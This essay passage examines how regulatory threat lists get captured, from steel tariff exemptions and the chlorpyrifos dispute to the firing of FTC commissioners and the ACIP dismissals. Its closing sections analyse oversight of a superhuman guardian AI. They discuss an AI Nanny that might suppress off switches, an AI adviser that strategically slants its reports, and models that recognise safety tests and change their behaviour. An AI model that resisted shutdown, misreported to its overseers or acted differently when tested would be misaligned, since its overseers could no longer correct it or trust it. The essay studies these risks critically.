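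If one investigator is paid whenever the decision isn't a compromise, searching one side earns the reward with probability x. Searching both sides earns it with probability 2x(1 − x), because evidence on the second side may cancel out the first. With x = 0.4, those chances are 40% and 48%, so the second search costs as much as the first but adds only eight percentage points. If x is above one half, a second search lowers the chance of payment, so no reward can make it worthwhile.

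Two advocates, each paid only if their own side wins, don't have this problem. Each can win only by searching, and then wins with probability x(1 − x), or 24%. A reward of K/0.24, or about 4.2K, is enough to keep both searching, while the lone investigator would need K/0.08, or 12.5K.

Advocates also need comparable resources. Suppose good evidence exists on both sides and a compromise would be right, but a side wins outright if only it finds its evidence. If each side finds its evidence 80% of the time, each wins outright in only 16% of cases. But if the furniture factory finds its evidence 80% of the time and its neighbours find theirs 10% of the time, the factory wins outright in 72% of cases and the neighbours in 2%. The inspectorate would then get most decisions wrong, even though both sides could present their case.

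### Steel users against steelmakers

President Trump's March 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium tested these conditions in practice. American companies could ask the Commerce Department to exempt a product that domestic mills did not make in sufficient quantity or quality. Domestic producers could object, and from September 2018 applicants could rebut the objections and objectors could reply.

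Mills and their customers had opposed interests, since a mill gained if its customers could not import. A mill's statement that it could make a certain grade of steel was partly a forecast, and officials often had no easy way to check it. Many applicants were small manufacturers who had to file separately for each size of product, while their largest opponents, such as Nucor and U.S. Steel, could object to hundreds of requests.

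The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that Commerce denied requests most often when producers objected. Those denials could have been right, because a mill that actually makes a product has good reason to object. But the department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the decisions were not transparent and rested on incomplete and inaccurate information.

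In the study by Fotak and colleagues, political donations influenced the China tariff exemptions but not the steel ones. The right to object may not explain the difference, because outsiders could comment on China tariff requests as well. The steel process therefore offers only modest support for the theory. It reliably produced an opponent, but nobody consistently checked the opponent's claims. An incumbent could also use the right to keep out a competitor, as Northside Hospital might by objecting to the second hospital's exemption.

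In February 2025 the administration stopped accepting new requests for exemptions. From May it let domestic producers ask it to extend the tariffs to more products containing steel or aluminium, and in August it added 407 product codes. Importers could comment on these requests but could no longer apply for exemptions.

### Finding an opponent

When nobody has both the motive and the means to object, a government can appoint someone to do it. The cheapest option is a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against whatever the decision-making body is inclined to do. The Catholic Church long appointed one to argue against proposed saints, but it is hard to tell how much difference this made. John Paul II, who reduced the role in 1983, canonised 482 people, far more than any earlier pope of the century, but he also wanted more saints and relaxed other requirements.

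Experiments give some reason to doubt that an official appointed to disagree will be effective. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with someone assigned to play devil's advocate. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, yet Hamas's attack in October 2023 still caught it unprepared, though one failure doesn't show that the unit was useless. An official who must disagree with everything is also easy to discount, and loses nothing personally if the harm continues.

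Many American states pay a public advocate to represent households when a utility wants to raise its prices. Stephen Littlechild (2009) found that settlements involving Florida's advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, accounted for about three quarters of the value of the price cuts over three decades, though some of those cuts might have happened anyway. Electricity bills are also an easy subject for an advocate, because households clearly want lower bills and the utilities' accounts are available.

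An advocate for people endangered by omissions would need legal powers as well as a salary. The villagers' advocate, for example, would have to be able to demand the timber firm's well tests and take the inspectorate to court if it ignored them. A levy on every firm that sells listed or potentially listed chemicals could fund the advocate's work.

Courts can force an agency to give reasons, but they are often reluctant to review inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law in a particular case. It was more willing to review a refusal to make a rule in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where it required the agency to give reasons based on the statute for not regulating greenhouse gases from cars. The villagers would have a better chance of contesting the preservative's absence from the list than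 of contesting an inspector's failure to seize one drum.

The dispute over chlorpyrifos, the insecticide with the long list of Stockholm exemptions, shows that a right to challenge can force a regulator to act, but slowly. American law bars pesticide residues on food unless the EPA permits them up to a set limit. In 2007 two environmental groups petitioned the agency to withdraw the limits for chlorpyrifos because of evidence that it harmed children's brains. The EPA gave no final answer until a court ordered it to respond, and in 2017 it refused. In 2021 a court ordered it to change or revoke the limits, and it revoked them all. Farm groups sued, and in 2023 a different court set the revocation aside because the EPA had not properly considered keeping some uses.

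Both sides had lawyers, evidence and a right to be given reasons, so this was close to the contest the theory requires. But chlorpyrifos residues stayed legal for the 14 years the EPA took to act on the petition, and manufacturers could keep selling the pesticide to farmers. If the permission had lapsed when the agency missed its deadline, the manufacturers would have been the ones pressing for a decision.

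## Does it matter who appoints the people who keep the list?

American judges could order the EPA to reconsider chlorpyrifos, but EPA officials still made the new decision. A company or politician who can choose those officials has less need to persuade them.

### Four sets of rules

The OPCW's Director-General picks the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board from candidates that member states nominate. Members may serve at most two consecutive three-year terms, and they elect their own chair (Tang and Curty, 2019, *Scientific Advisory Board Briefing to States Parties*). Tang and Curty, then the Board's chair and vice-chair, did not mention any procedure for dismissing a member or declaring a conflict of interest.

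The Stockholm Convention's review committee has 31 members. The Conference of the Parties divides the seats among the world's regions and appoints experts whom governments designate.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which summarises research for governments. The panel has some of the newest appointment rules, although it does not keep a threat list. Candidates applied through an open call, and the Secretary-General proposed 40 of them. The General Assembly approved the 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

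Many American commissions limit how many members may belong to one party. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, the limit is three of the five commissioners.

| | Who nominates | Who selects | Who can dismiss | Conflicts to declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Board | Member states | The Director-General | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stockholm committee | Governments | The Conference of the Parties | In practice, the expert's own government | Business, financial and professional interests |
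| UN panel on AI | Open call | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Unclear | Financial, professional and personal interests |
| FTC | The president | The Senate confirms | The president, at will since June 2026 | Personal finances; commissioners may hold no other job |

Declarations of interest miss some of the strongest influences. Many members of the Stockholm committee work for the governments that designated them, so an expert from a country that makes an insecticide can face pressure from home without having a private interest to declare. The UN panel's cap on members who share a nationality or employer works better here because it limits how many seats one country or company can influence, whatever the members disclose.

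### Fifteen members and one patron

Suppose the invented inspectorate hands its list to a board of 15. Each member has a 30% chance of being captured, independently of the others, and captured members vote together. The chance that they form a majority is

P(8 or more) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(15−k), for k from 8 to 15, ≈ 0.05

If all 15 members answer instead to one patron with a 30% chance of being captured, the whole board has that same 30% chance of being captured together. Between these extremes, three patrons might control five seats each.

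| Who influences the members | Chance of a captured majority | Chance of at least one captured member |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen separate patrons | 5% | 99.5% |
| Three patrons with five seats each | 22% | 66% |
| One patron | 30% | 30% |

A board with independent members is six times safer than one with a single patron if it decides by majority vote, but much less safe if it must be unanimous, because one captured member can then block any decision. Adding diverse members to the Security Council's sanctions committee, for example, would mostly add people who could block an innocent person's removal from the list.

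The Stockholm committee tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority vote. In 2009 it voted to move ahead with endosulfan, an insecticide made by a state-owned Indian company, over the Indian member's objection. The conference listed endosulfan in 2011.

A two-thirds rule makes it easier for captured members to block a decision. On the board of 15, independently captured members would have the ten votes needed to force a decision through only 0.4% of the time, but they would have the six needed to block one 28% of the time. It therefore makes sense to require two thirds for granting an exemption, where the danger is a favour to the furniture factory, and a simple majority for listing a substance, where the danger is that the timber firm's friends will block it. The drawback is that applicants like the second hospital would also need ten votes.

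The 5% figure is too high if captured members answer to rival interests and vote against each other. But if each member were more likely than not to be captured, appointing members independently would increase the risk, even under majority voting. With a 60% chance for each, captured members would hold a majority 79% of the time, compared with 60% under one patron.

People who are appointed separately can also share the same influences. Luigi Zingales, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, asks whether special interests could capture academic economists as a profession. Regulators who relied on the economists' seemingly neutral advice would then favour those interests, even if nobody had influenced the regulators directly. Fifteen toxicologists from 15 countries could have a similar problem if the same few companies had funded most of the research in their field.

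### How much do financial ties sway votes?

The best data on advisers with conflicts of interest come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective. The agency does not have to follow these votes, but it usually does.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, yet only 1% of committee members sat out because of one. The link between conflicts and votes was weak. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug but would not have reversed any majority.

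Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) separated different kinds of tie in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, using 15 years of votes by nearly 1,400 members:

| Member's financial ties | Chance of voting for the company's drug |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Only to the company under review | 63% |
| A seat on that company's own advisory board, and no ties to competitors | 84% |

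Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no bias towards it.

The two studies are more consistent than they may seem. At a typical meeting, about 13% of members had a tie to the company under review, or about two people on a committee of 15. If each is 11 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the company gains about a fifth of a vote on average. That will rarely change the result, but it could when the committee is evenly split.

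Neither study can show that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already think well of their products. But an expert who advises only the applicant is a poor choice of judge, whether the payment or the favorable opinion came first. A rule against exclusive ties would remove the most one-sided voters while keeping people who work with several firms. A ban on all ties would exclude more expertise. Eastern Research Group found in a 2007 report for the FDA that advisers with conflicts tended to have stronger scientific credentials.

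Officials can also use conflict-of-interest rules to decide which side gets seats. In October 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, saying that the money compromised their independence. It did not bar scientists employed by the companies it regulates. Federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020 because the EPA had not adequately justified it.

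### Do party-balance rules work?

A president could get around a party-balance rule by appointing sympathetic members of the other party. In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel studied more than 500 appointees to 23 agencies to see whether presidents do this. They found that appointees from the other party usually had substantially different politics from the president's own. The gap had grown over time, as fewer conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans were left to choose from.

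So the rules change who serves, but that does not show that the agencies make better decisions. A Republican and a Democrat who disagree about most things may both be close to the timber industry. A balanced body can also deadlock. No party may hold more than three of the Federal Election Commission's six seats, and the commission needs four votes to open an investigation, so three members from either party can protect a politician from scrutiny by voting no.

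### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its list contains useful things rather than dangerous ones, but other bodies act on it in much the same automatic way. The government explained in *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that insurers and Medicaid must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends, and that a federal programme buys vaccines for children from a list ACIP sets.

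On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. There had once been a good case for this complaint, but the problem had mostly gone by the time he dismissed them. Kanter and colleagues (2025) found that 43% of ACIP's members reported a conflict in 2000, compared with 5% in 2024.

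Kennedy announced the first eight replacements two days later and added others over the following months. ACIP's charter requires members who know about vaccines or their use, according to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that the new committee was probably not "fairly balanced", as the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). He suspended the appointments of 13 of the committee's members and the votes it had taken.

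The appointment rules therefore had some force, but applying them took nine months, and the order did not bring back the old members. Murphy found that about six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience with vaccines, according to the educational website History of Vaccines. Only two of the 15 kept their seats, so the order must also have suspended at least four members with that experience.

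The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that, at a hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said it was hard to tell what harm the suspension was meant to address. By then ACIP had not met since Murphy's ruling and had cancelled two meetings. CIDRAP's *Vaccine lawsuit against Kennedy could reach Supreme Court* points out that Kennedy could still name new members, but the medical groups were likely to challenge any who had not gone through the established procedure.

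A committee that can't meet can't change its list. That protected the existing recommendations for a while, but it also meant nobody could add a new vaccine in the usual way.

Both parties have dismissed advisers wholesale. In March 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, removed more than 40 members of two scientific committees that the previous administration had filled, saying he wanted to restore scientific integrity. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the same two committees in January 2025. Each side could say it was undoing the other's capture, and each purge made the next one easier to defend. Staggered fixed terms would normally stop one administration from choosing a whole committee, but they can't if it is able to dismiss everyone at once.

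### The president's power to fire

Advisers have always had weak job security, but for 90 years American law gave members of many commissions much more. The president could remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them would not fit his administration's priorities.

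One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such restrictions. The president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

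The FTC's party-balance rule was not at issue in the case, but it now offers much less protection. No party may hold more than three seats, but the other party isn't guaranteed any, so a president can fire the opposition's members and leave their seats empty without breaking the rule.

The democratic argument for the decision is serious. Suppose the last minister packed the inspectorate with friends of the timber firm and gave them seven-year terms. Voters then elect a government that has promised to list the wood preservative. If the new minister can't fire the inspectors, the villagers may keep drinking poisoned water for years, and the minister can truthfully tell them that someone else is to blame. The Supreme Court argued more generally that officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people, whereas dividing executive power, in Alexander Hamilton's words, "tends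 to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports that Justice Elena Kagan had warned at an earlier stage of the case that free removal might end the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence". Members who can lose their jobs over a single vote have a strong reason to follow whoever can fire them. In the extreme case, all 15 members of the board depend on one person even though they were chosen separately, and the chance of a captured majority rises from 5% to 30%.

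The democratic argument is strongest for officials who decide how much risk to accept. Voters are entitled to choose between cheaper timber and cleaner wells, but an election can't determine whether timber preservative is in the water. If elected leaders can dismiss well testers at will, they mostly gain control over the reported results.

American law may still leave room for this distinction. The Supreme Court said that its rule need not cover a body with no executive power, and it treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a special case. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that, in a separate ruling the same day, the Court found the administration had fired a Federal Reserve governor without first letting her argue her case.

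Scientists who only advise are more likely to keep legal protection from being fired than scientists whose advice binds others. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services insurers must cover. It did so largely because the health secretary could fire the members at will and review their recommendations.

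The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also require a quorum. If the FTC needed four members to act, a president's party could not run it with only its own three commissioners. But a president who wanted no enforcement could then leave seats empty. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in spring 2025. A quorum rule for a threat list would be safest if exemptions lapsed and listings stayed in place when the board couldn't meet.

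### Splitting the job between regulators

A government can also divide the work among several regulators without changing anyone's job security. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999) argue for this in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior*. In their model, regulators learn things about a firm that they could profit from hiding. A single regulator who knows everything can offer to hide all of it in return for a bribe. Separate regulators each know only part of it, which limits what any one of them can offer and makes corrupt deals harder to arrange.

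Suppose staying off the list is worth $2 million to the timber firm, and an official would hide the evidence for $1.2 million. The firm profits from the bribe if one official holds all the evidence. But if two officials each hold enough to expose the danger, the firm must bribe both, and the $2.4 million total is more than it gains by staying off the list.

The benefit of having two offices disappears if either one can give the firm what it wants on its own. If each office has an independent 30% chance of capture, a firm that needs both will succeed 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), while a firm that needs only one will succeed 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

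Nolan McCarty argues that even an entirely honest regulator may lack the expertise to make good rules for a very complex industry such as finance. Dividing the staff can make this worse. If an inspectorate with two experts on wood preservatives were split in two, each expert would lose the colleague who might catch a mistake. McCarty recommends giving regulators careers and training that depend less on the industry.

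Moss and Carpenter point out that the two problems can look alike from outside, since in both the regulator's decisions favour the firm. Splitting the office may solve the problem if officials are hiding what they know, but may make it worse if they don't know enough, so a reformer needs to know which is the case.

The inspectorate might get most of the benefit by dividing the decision but not the expertise. It could keep its scientists together and have them report to two boards with different appointers. Either board could list a substance, but both would have to approve an exemption. If each board had a 30% chance of being captured, the timber firm could keep its preservative off the list only 9% of the time, and the furniture factory would get its exemption no more often.

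The drawback would be more unjustified listings and refusals, because the maker of the old paint stripper would need only one friendly board to get its citrus rival listed. That seems acceptable when the listed dangers are grave, since the citrus firm is better placed than the villagers to challenge a mistake.

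## What changes when the enforcer is far more capable than its overseers?

Two boards can check an inspectorate's decision on the wood preservative because both can understand the evidence. Board members may need a toxicologist's help, but toxicologists can usually explain their reasoning. A guardian AI such as the AI Nanny might not be able to explain its reasoning to its overseers, the people meant to direct and correct it. They would face a capability gap, meaning that the AI would exceed them in knowledge, reasoning and speed.

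### The AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes such a system. Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He thought building a vastly superhuman AI that reliably stayed friendly was far too hard for the time being, so he suggested building a mildly superhuman one to keep the world safe while people worked on the harder problem.

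The AI Nanny would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and buildings. Its goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. Four of its other rules resemble parts of an ordinary regulatory system:

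| Rule | Closest ordinary equivalent | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Expiry date | The calendar sets the limit, but someone must decide which AI qualifies |
| Avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance | Vote | The AI, by predicting what people would think |
| Stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it is misinterpreting its goals | Challenge right | The AI, which decides whether the critics are right |
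| Prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals | Threat list | The AI |

The last rule lets the AI write part of its own threat list, because the AI Nanny would have to suppress any technology that made its work impossible. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can't add a chemical on the grounds that it makes their work harder. The technologies the AI suppressed would plausibly include a rival AI built by terrorists, but also a device for jamming its surveillance or an off switch. If people invented a better way to find faults in the AI, it might reasonably predict that they would use it to shut the AI down.

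The majority rule might prevent the worst abuses, since most people would presumably oppose a ban on off switches. But the AI would predict public opinion instead of holding a vote, and people could not correct a bad prediction about an action they had never heard of. Goertzel also did not say how large a "strong majority" must be.

The openness rule covers only misinterpretation. A critic could point out that the AI had taken "threaten" too broadly, but people who decided that the goal itself had been a mistake would run into the AI's inhibition against changing its goals. Goertzel admitted that this was a tough problem with no perfect solution, and that the AI might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded. He answered only "Oops" to an imagined question about what would happen if a fatal flaw came to light soon after launch, when it was too late to undo.

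Goertzel suggested that if the hard problems were still unsolved when the AI Nanny reached its 200-year limit, people could launch it again for another couple of centuries. As with the Stockholm exemptions, much would depend on who decided on renewal, and the AI would probably supply most of the evidence for that decision.

Goertzel offered a sketch to provoke discussion, not as a specification, but whether to give AI this kind of authority has since become actively debated. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand some authority to superintelligent AI and that leaders at Meta and OpenAI objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic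 CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

### Captured lists, slanted advice and honest advice that nobody can verify

Outsiders could capture the threat list while the AI faithfully obeyed it. Suppose the maker of the old paint stripper gets its citrus rival listed. Human inspectors would need months to find every can, and some of them might deliberately overlook cans or call a journalist. An AI with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots could seize every can in a day, without that delay or resistance.

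Goertzel considered an extreme form of capture, in which the developers secretly program the AI to obey only them. He argued that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected it might kidnap and torture them for the password. This is a weak safeguard because kidnappers would act on suspicion, so leaving out the override would not protect the developers. His other suggestion, to build the AI through an open, international and democratic process, is more promising. However, someone who could edit the threat list would not need a password to direct the AI.

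The AI could also shape the list through the information it supplies, even if people made every decision. Even without being hostile, it might give safety a little more weight than its overseers do, and cheap furniture a little less, and describe each chemical in a way that reflects those priorities.

Finally, the AI could be completely honest without its overseers being able to tell. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that it is honest and a 20% chance that it calls everything dangerous. One chemical in ten really is dangerous. The chance that the AI raises an alarm about a given chemical is

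0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

and the chance that the chemical is dangerous is 0.1, so an alarm is right only about 36% of the time (0.1/0.28) as far as the overseers can tell. They might well ignore a true warning from an honest AI. If they decided to trust it anyway, they would have no protection if it turned out to be the other kind.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. An AI that refused to enforce corrupt listings would be harder for outsiders to capture. But it would have to judge for itself which listings were corrupt, and its overseers would have to trust its judgment.

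### Why honest regulators defer to firms

Human regulators already face a milder version of this problem. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a legislature deciding whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can find out only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. McCarty found that outcomes favour the firm more as policy becomes more complex.

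A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this requires no corruption. The inspectorate wants the timber firm to use 5 grams of preservative per plank, enough to stop rot without poisoning wells. The firm would rather use 7. Only the firm knows how to set its machinery for a particular dose.

| How complex the machinery is | Result if the inspectorate sets the controls | Result if the firm does | Better choice for the inspectorate |
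|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4 or 6 grams | 7 grams | Set the controls itself |
| Complex | 1 or 9 grams | 7 grams | Leave it to the firm |

With complex machinery, the inspectorate would miss its target by 4 grams, while the firm would miss that target by only 2. An honest inspectorate therefore defers to the firm, even without bribes or friendships.

Moss and Carpenter point out that this outcome may even be the best available for the public if the alternatives are banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

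In McCarty's model, a tougher agency can end up knowing less. If the agency's goals differ greatly from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears the agency will use the results against it, and the agency then has less to learn from.

A guardian AI would know far more about its work than anyone overseeing it, like a timber firm that knows more about its business than the agency overseeing it. An agency that distrusts the firm can at least hire away its chemists. The AI's overseers could not hire a person who understood its work as well as it did, though they might use another AI.

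The model does not cover every complex industry. Moss and Carpenter give American drug regulation as an exception, because the information that regulation produces can outweigh the firms' advantage. Developing a drug is extremely complicated, but a company must run trials that show whether patients get better before selling it, so regulators do not need to be able to invent the drug themselves.

### How much can a biased adviser tell you?

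When nobody can check an adviser's claims, even a small difference in goals limits what the adviser can credibly say. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and their standard example can easily be adapted to a threat list.

Suppose a chemical's danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The AI knows the exact figure. The overseers decide how strictly to control the chemical, also from 0 to 1, and want the strictness to match the danger. The AI prefers a strictness that exceeds the danger by a bias, b. It can tell the overseers anything without penalty, and they know b but can't check what it tells them.

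With a bias of 0.05, the AI would aim for a strictness of 0.45 for a chemical with a danger of 0.40. If the overseers believed its figures, it would report a danger of 0.45. They could subtract 0.05 from every report, but then it would report 0.50. It would offset any further correction in the same way, so the overseers can't believe any exact figure it reports.

Broad categories can be believable, though. With this bias, the AI can credibly use three:

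| Message | Actual danger | Overseers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

When the danger is 0.40, the AI prefers a strictness of 0.45. Reporting "medium" leads to 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, and reporting "high" leads to 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The AI therefore truthfully reports "medium", because that result is closer to what it prefers.

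The categories must get longer as the danger rises. At the boundary between two categories, the AI must be indifferent between them, so its preferred strictness (the boundary plus b) has to lie halfway between the overseers' two responses. This happens only if the upper category is longer than the lower one by 4b. If there are N categories and the shortest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to

Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

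Since ℓ must be positive, the AI can convey at most N distinguishable messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Bias | Most messages the AI can convey | Overseers' typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |

With a bias of 0.25, the AI sends the same message whatever it knows, so the overseers learn nothing by asking it. At any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the overseers ignore the AI, so the table shows the best case for them.

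An AI biased towards strictness can distinguish small dangers from one another better than large ones. With a bias of 0.05, its "high" category covers everything from a moderately harmful solvent to the worst possible chemical, and this is the range where overseers most need precision.

The formula does not include the AI's intelligence. In this model, the AI only needs to know one number that the overseers don't. A wider capability gap matters if it means the overseers can check less of what the AI tells them. A bias of 0.05 would do little harm if they could measure the danger themselves. In the model, they also know the AI's bias, but real overseers might not.

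Consulting several advisers helps somewhat, but Lu (2017) found that they still convey only part of what they know if the overseers' conclusions must withstand small errors in what the advisers observe. Overseers do best to choose advisers with small biases in opposite directions.

Language models have so far revealed more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play the adviser nearly 40,000 times. The study excluded one model from the combined results because it often ignored the required format. The others conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows, usually by stating the true figure plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Human subjects in similar experiments also often reveal more than the theory predicts.

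This is only mildly reassuring. The simulated overseers could undo the exaggeration because the researchers had calibrated them against the true figures, which real overseers would not have. The more advanced models could also play strategically when the researchers told them how many categories the theory predicts. They then stated a correct category in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. An AI that had learned from experience which messages achieved its goals might play strategically without being told this.

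### Rost's six dimensions

In Sobel and Crawford's model, problems start when the AI wants something different from its overseers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that oversight breaks down even if the AI is trying to do its job. Rost imagines a superintelligent authority with a limited remit, such as monitoring catastrophic risks. Human institutions can override or dissolve it, and they must reauthorise it periodically. He tests it on six dimensions:

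| Dimension | Question | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the people it governs understand and accept its reasons? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is contested |
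| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions, however well it treats them? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Could everyone else cope if it failed? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A failure is structural if it comes from the capability gap and would persist however people built the system.

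The subsidiarity failure could happen gradually through a threat list. An AI handles nerve agents so well that the legislature also puts it in charge of pesticides, and then food additives. In an epidemic it goes beyond its remit, saves many lives and receives permission afterwards. Every step is sensible and most are democratic, but after thirty years it controls nearly everything. Rost thinks that clear legal limits, enforced by an independent reviewer, could help. For resilience, he suggests several AIs that check one another, so that a single failure does not bring down the whole system.

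Rost is less hopeful about legitimacy. He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A company that sells software for predicting reoffending may keep its formula secret, but a statistician could understand the formula if a court disclosed it. Disclosure wouldn't help if the reasoning were beyond human understanding. Rost concedes that if better tools could make an AI's reasoning understandable, this failure would become an engineering problem.

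On corrigibility, he cites the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war within sixteen days and resigned. But Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. A guardian AI with 200 years in office might have no such reason to leave.

Rost's most important claim for threat lists is that the three parts of accountability, which he calls transparency, answerability and sanction, would all fail together with a superintelligent authority. He argues that each depends on overseers who can judge the authority's performance. In a central bank, the three work fairly independently. A bank may explain its interest rate decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a different one. If all three failed together, they would offer little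 more protection than one, like a board of 15 whose members all answer to one patron.

### Is the capability gap really to blame?

Part of Rost's conclusion, that the usual mechanisms fail under a radical capability gap, is almost a tautology. He calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for those mechanisms to work. He answers a related objection, that his democratic criteria guarantee that any superintelligent authority fails, by showing that the criteria give mixed results for existing institutions. But this does not establish how large a gap has to be to count as radical, or whether size is what matters.

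In many cases, a large gap does little harm. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do, whether the answer came from a child or a superintelligence. Likewise, if the AI reports that the preservative is poisoning wells, the villagers can have the water tested without understanding how the AI reached that conclusion.

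Economic theory also suggests that most of the damage comes from the inability to check what an adviser says. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Sobel and Crawford's, in which advisers can lie, with models in which they can withhold information but can't lie. In both kinds of model, the adviser knows more than the decision-maker and wants something different. But in Milgrom and Roberts's model, which is of the second kind, a sceptical inspectorate could work out even the result that the timber firm hid.

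Rost (2026) makes much the same point in a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. International nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, and he observes that they don't have to be as capable as the people they inspect. He thinks judging an AI's capabilities is different, because tests can show it has an ability but can't prove it lacks one. Advanced models can also recognise some safety tests and change their behaviour.

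The companion paper rates six existing arrangements on the same dimensions, and its results do not fit a simple story about capability:

| Arrangement | Capability of the AI | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps judges with sentencing | Low | Strained |
| Medical devices that the FDA regulates | Low to moderate | Strong |
| Models that the UK's AI Security Institute tests | Frontier | Adequate |
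| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Frontier | Failing |

Accountability can be poor for simple software that a company keeps secret and adequate for some of the most capable models. The two frontier arrangements differ mainly in that only one has an outside institution that runs tests and publishes results. The ratings are one person's judgments, and no current arrangement oversees anything like the AI Nanny. Rost says his sample can't separate the effects of capability from those of weak institutions. Still, the ratings give little support to the idea that a capability gap alone makes accountability fail.

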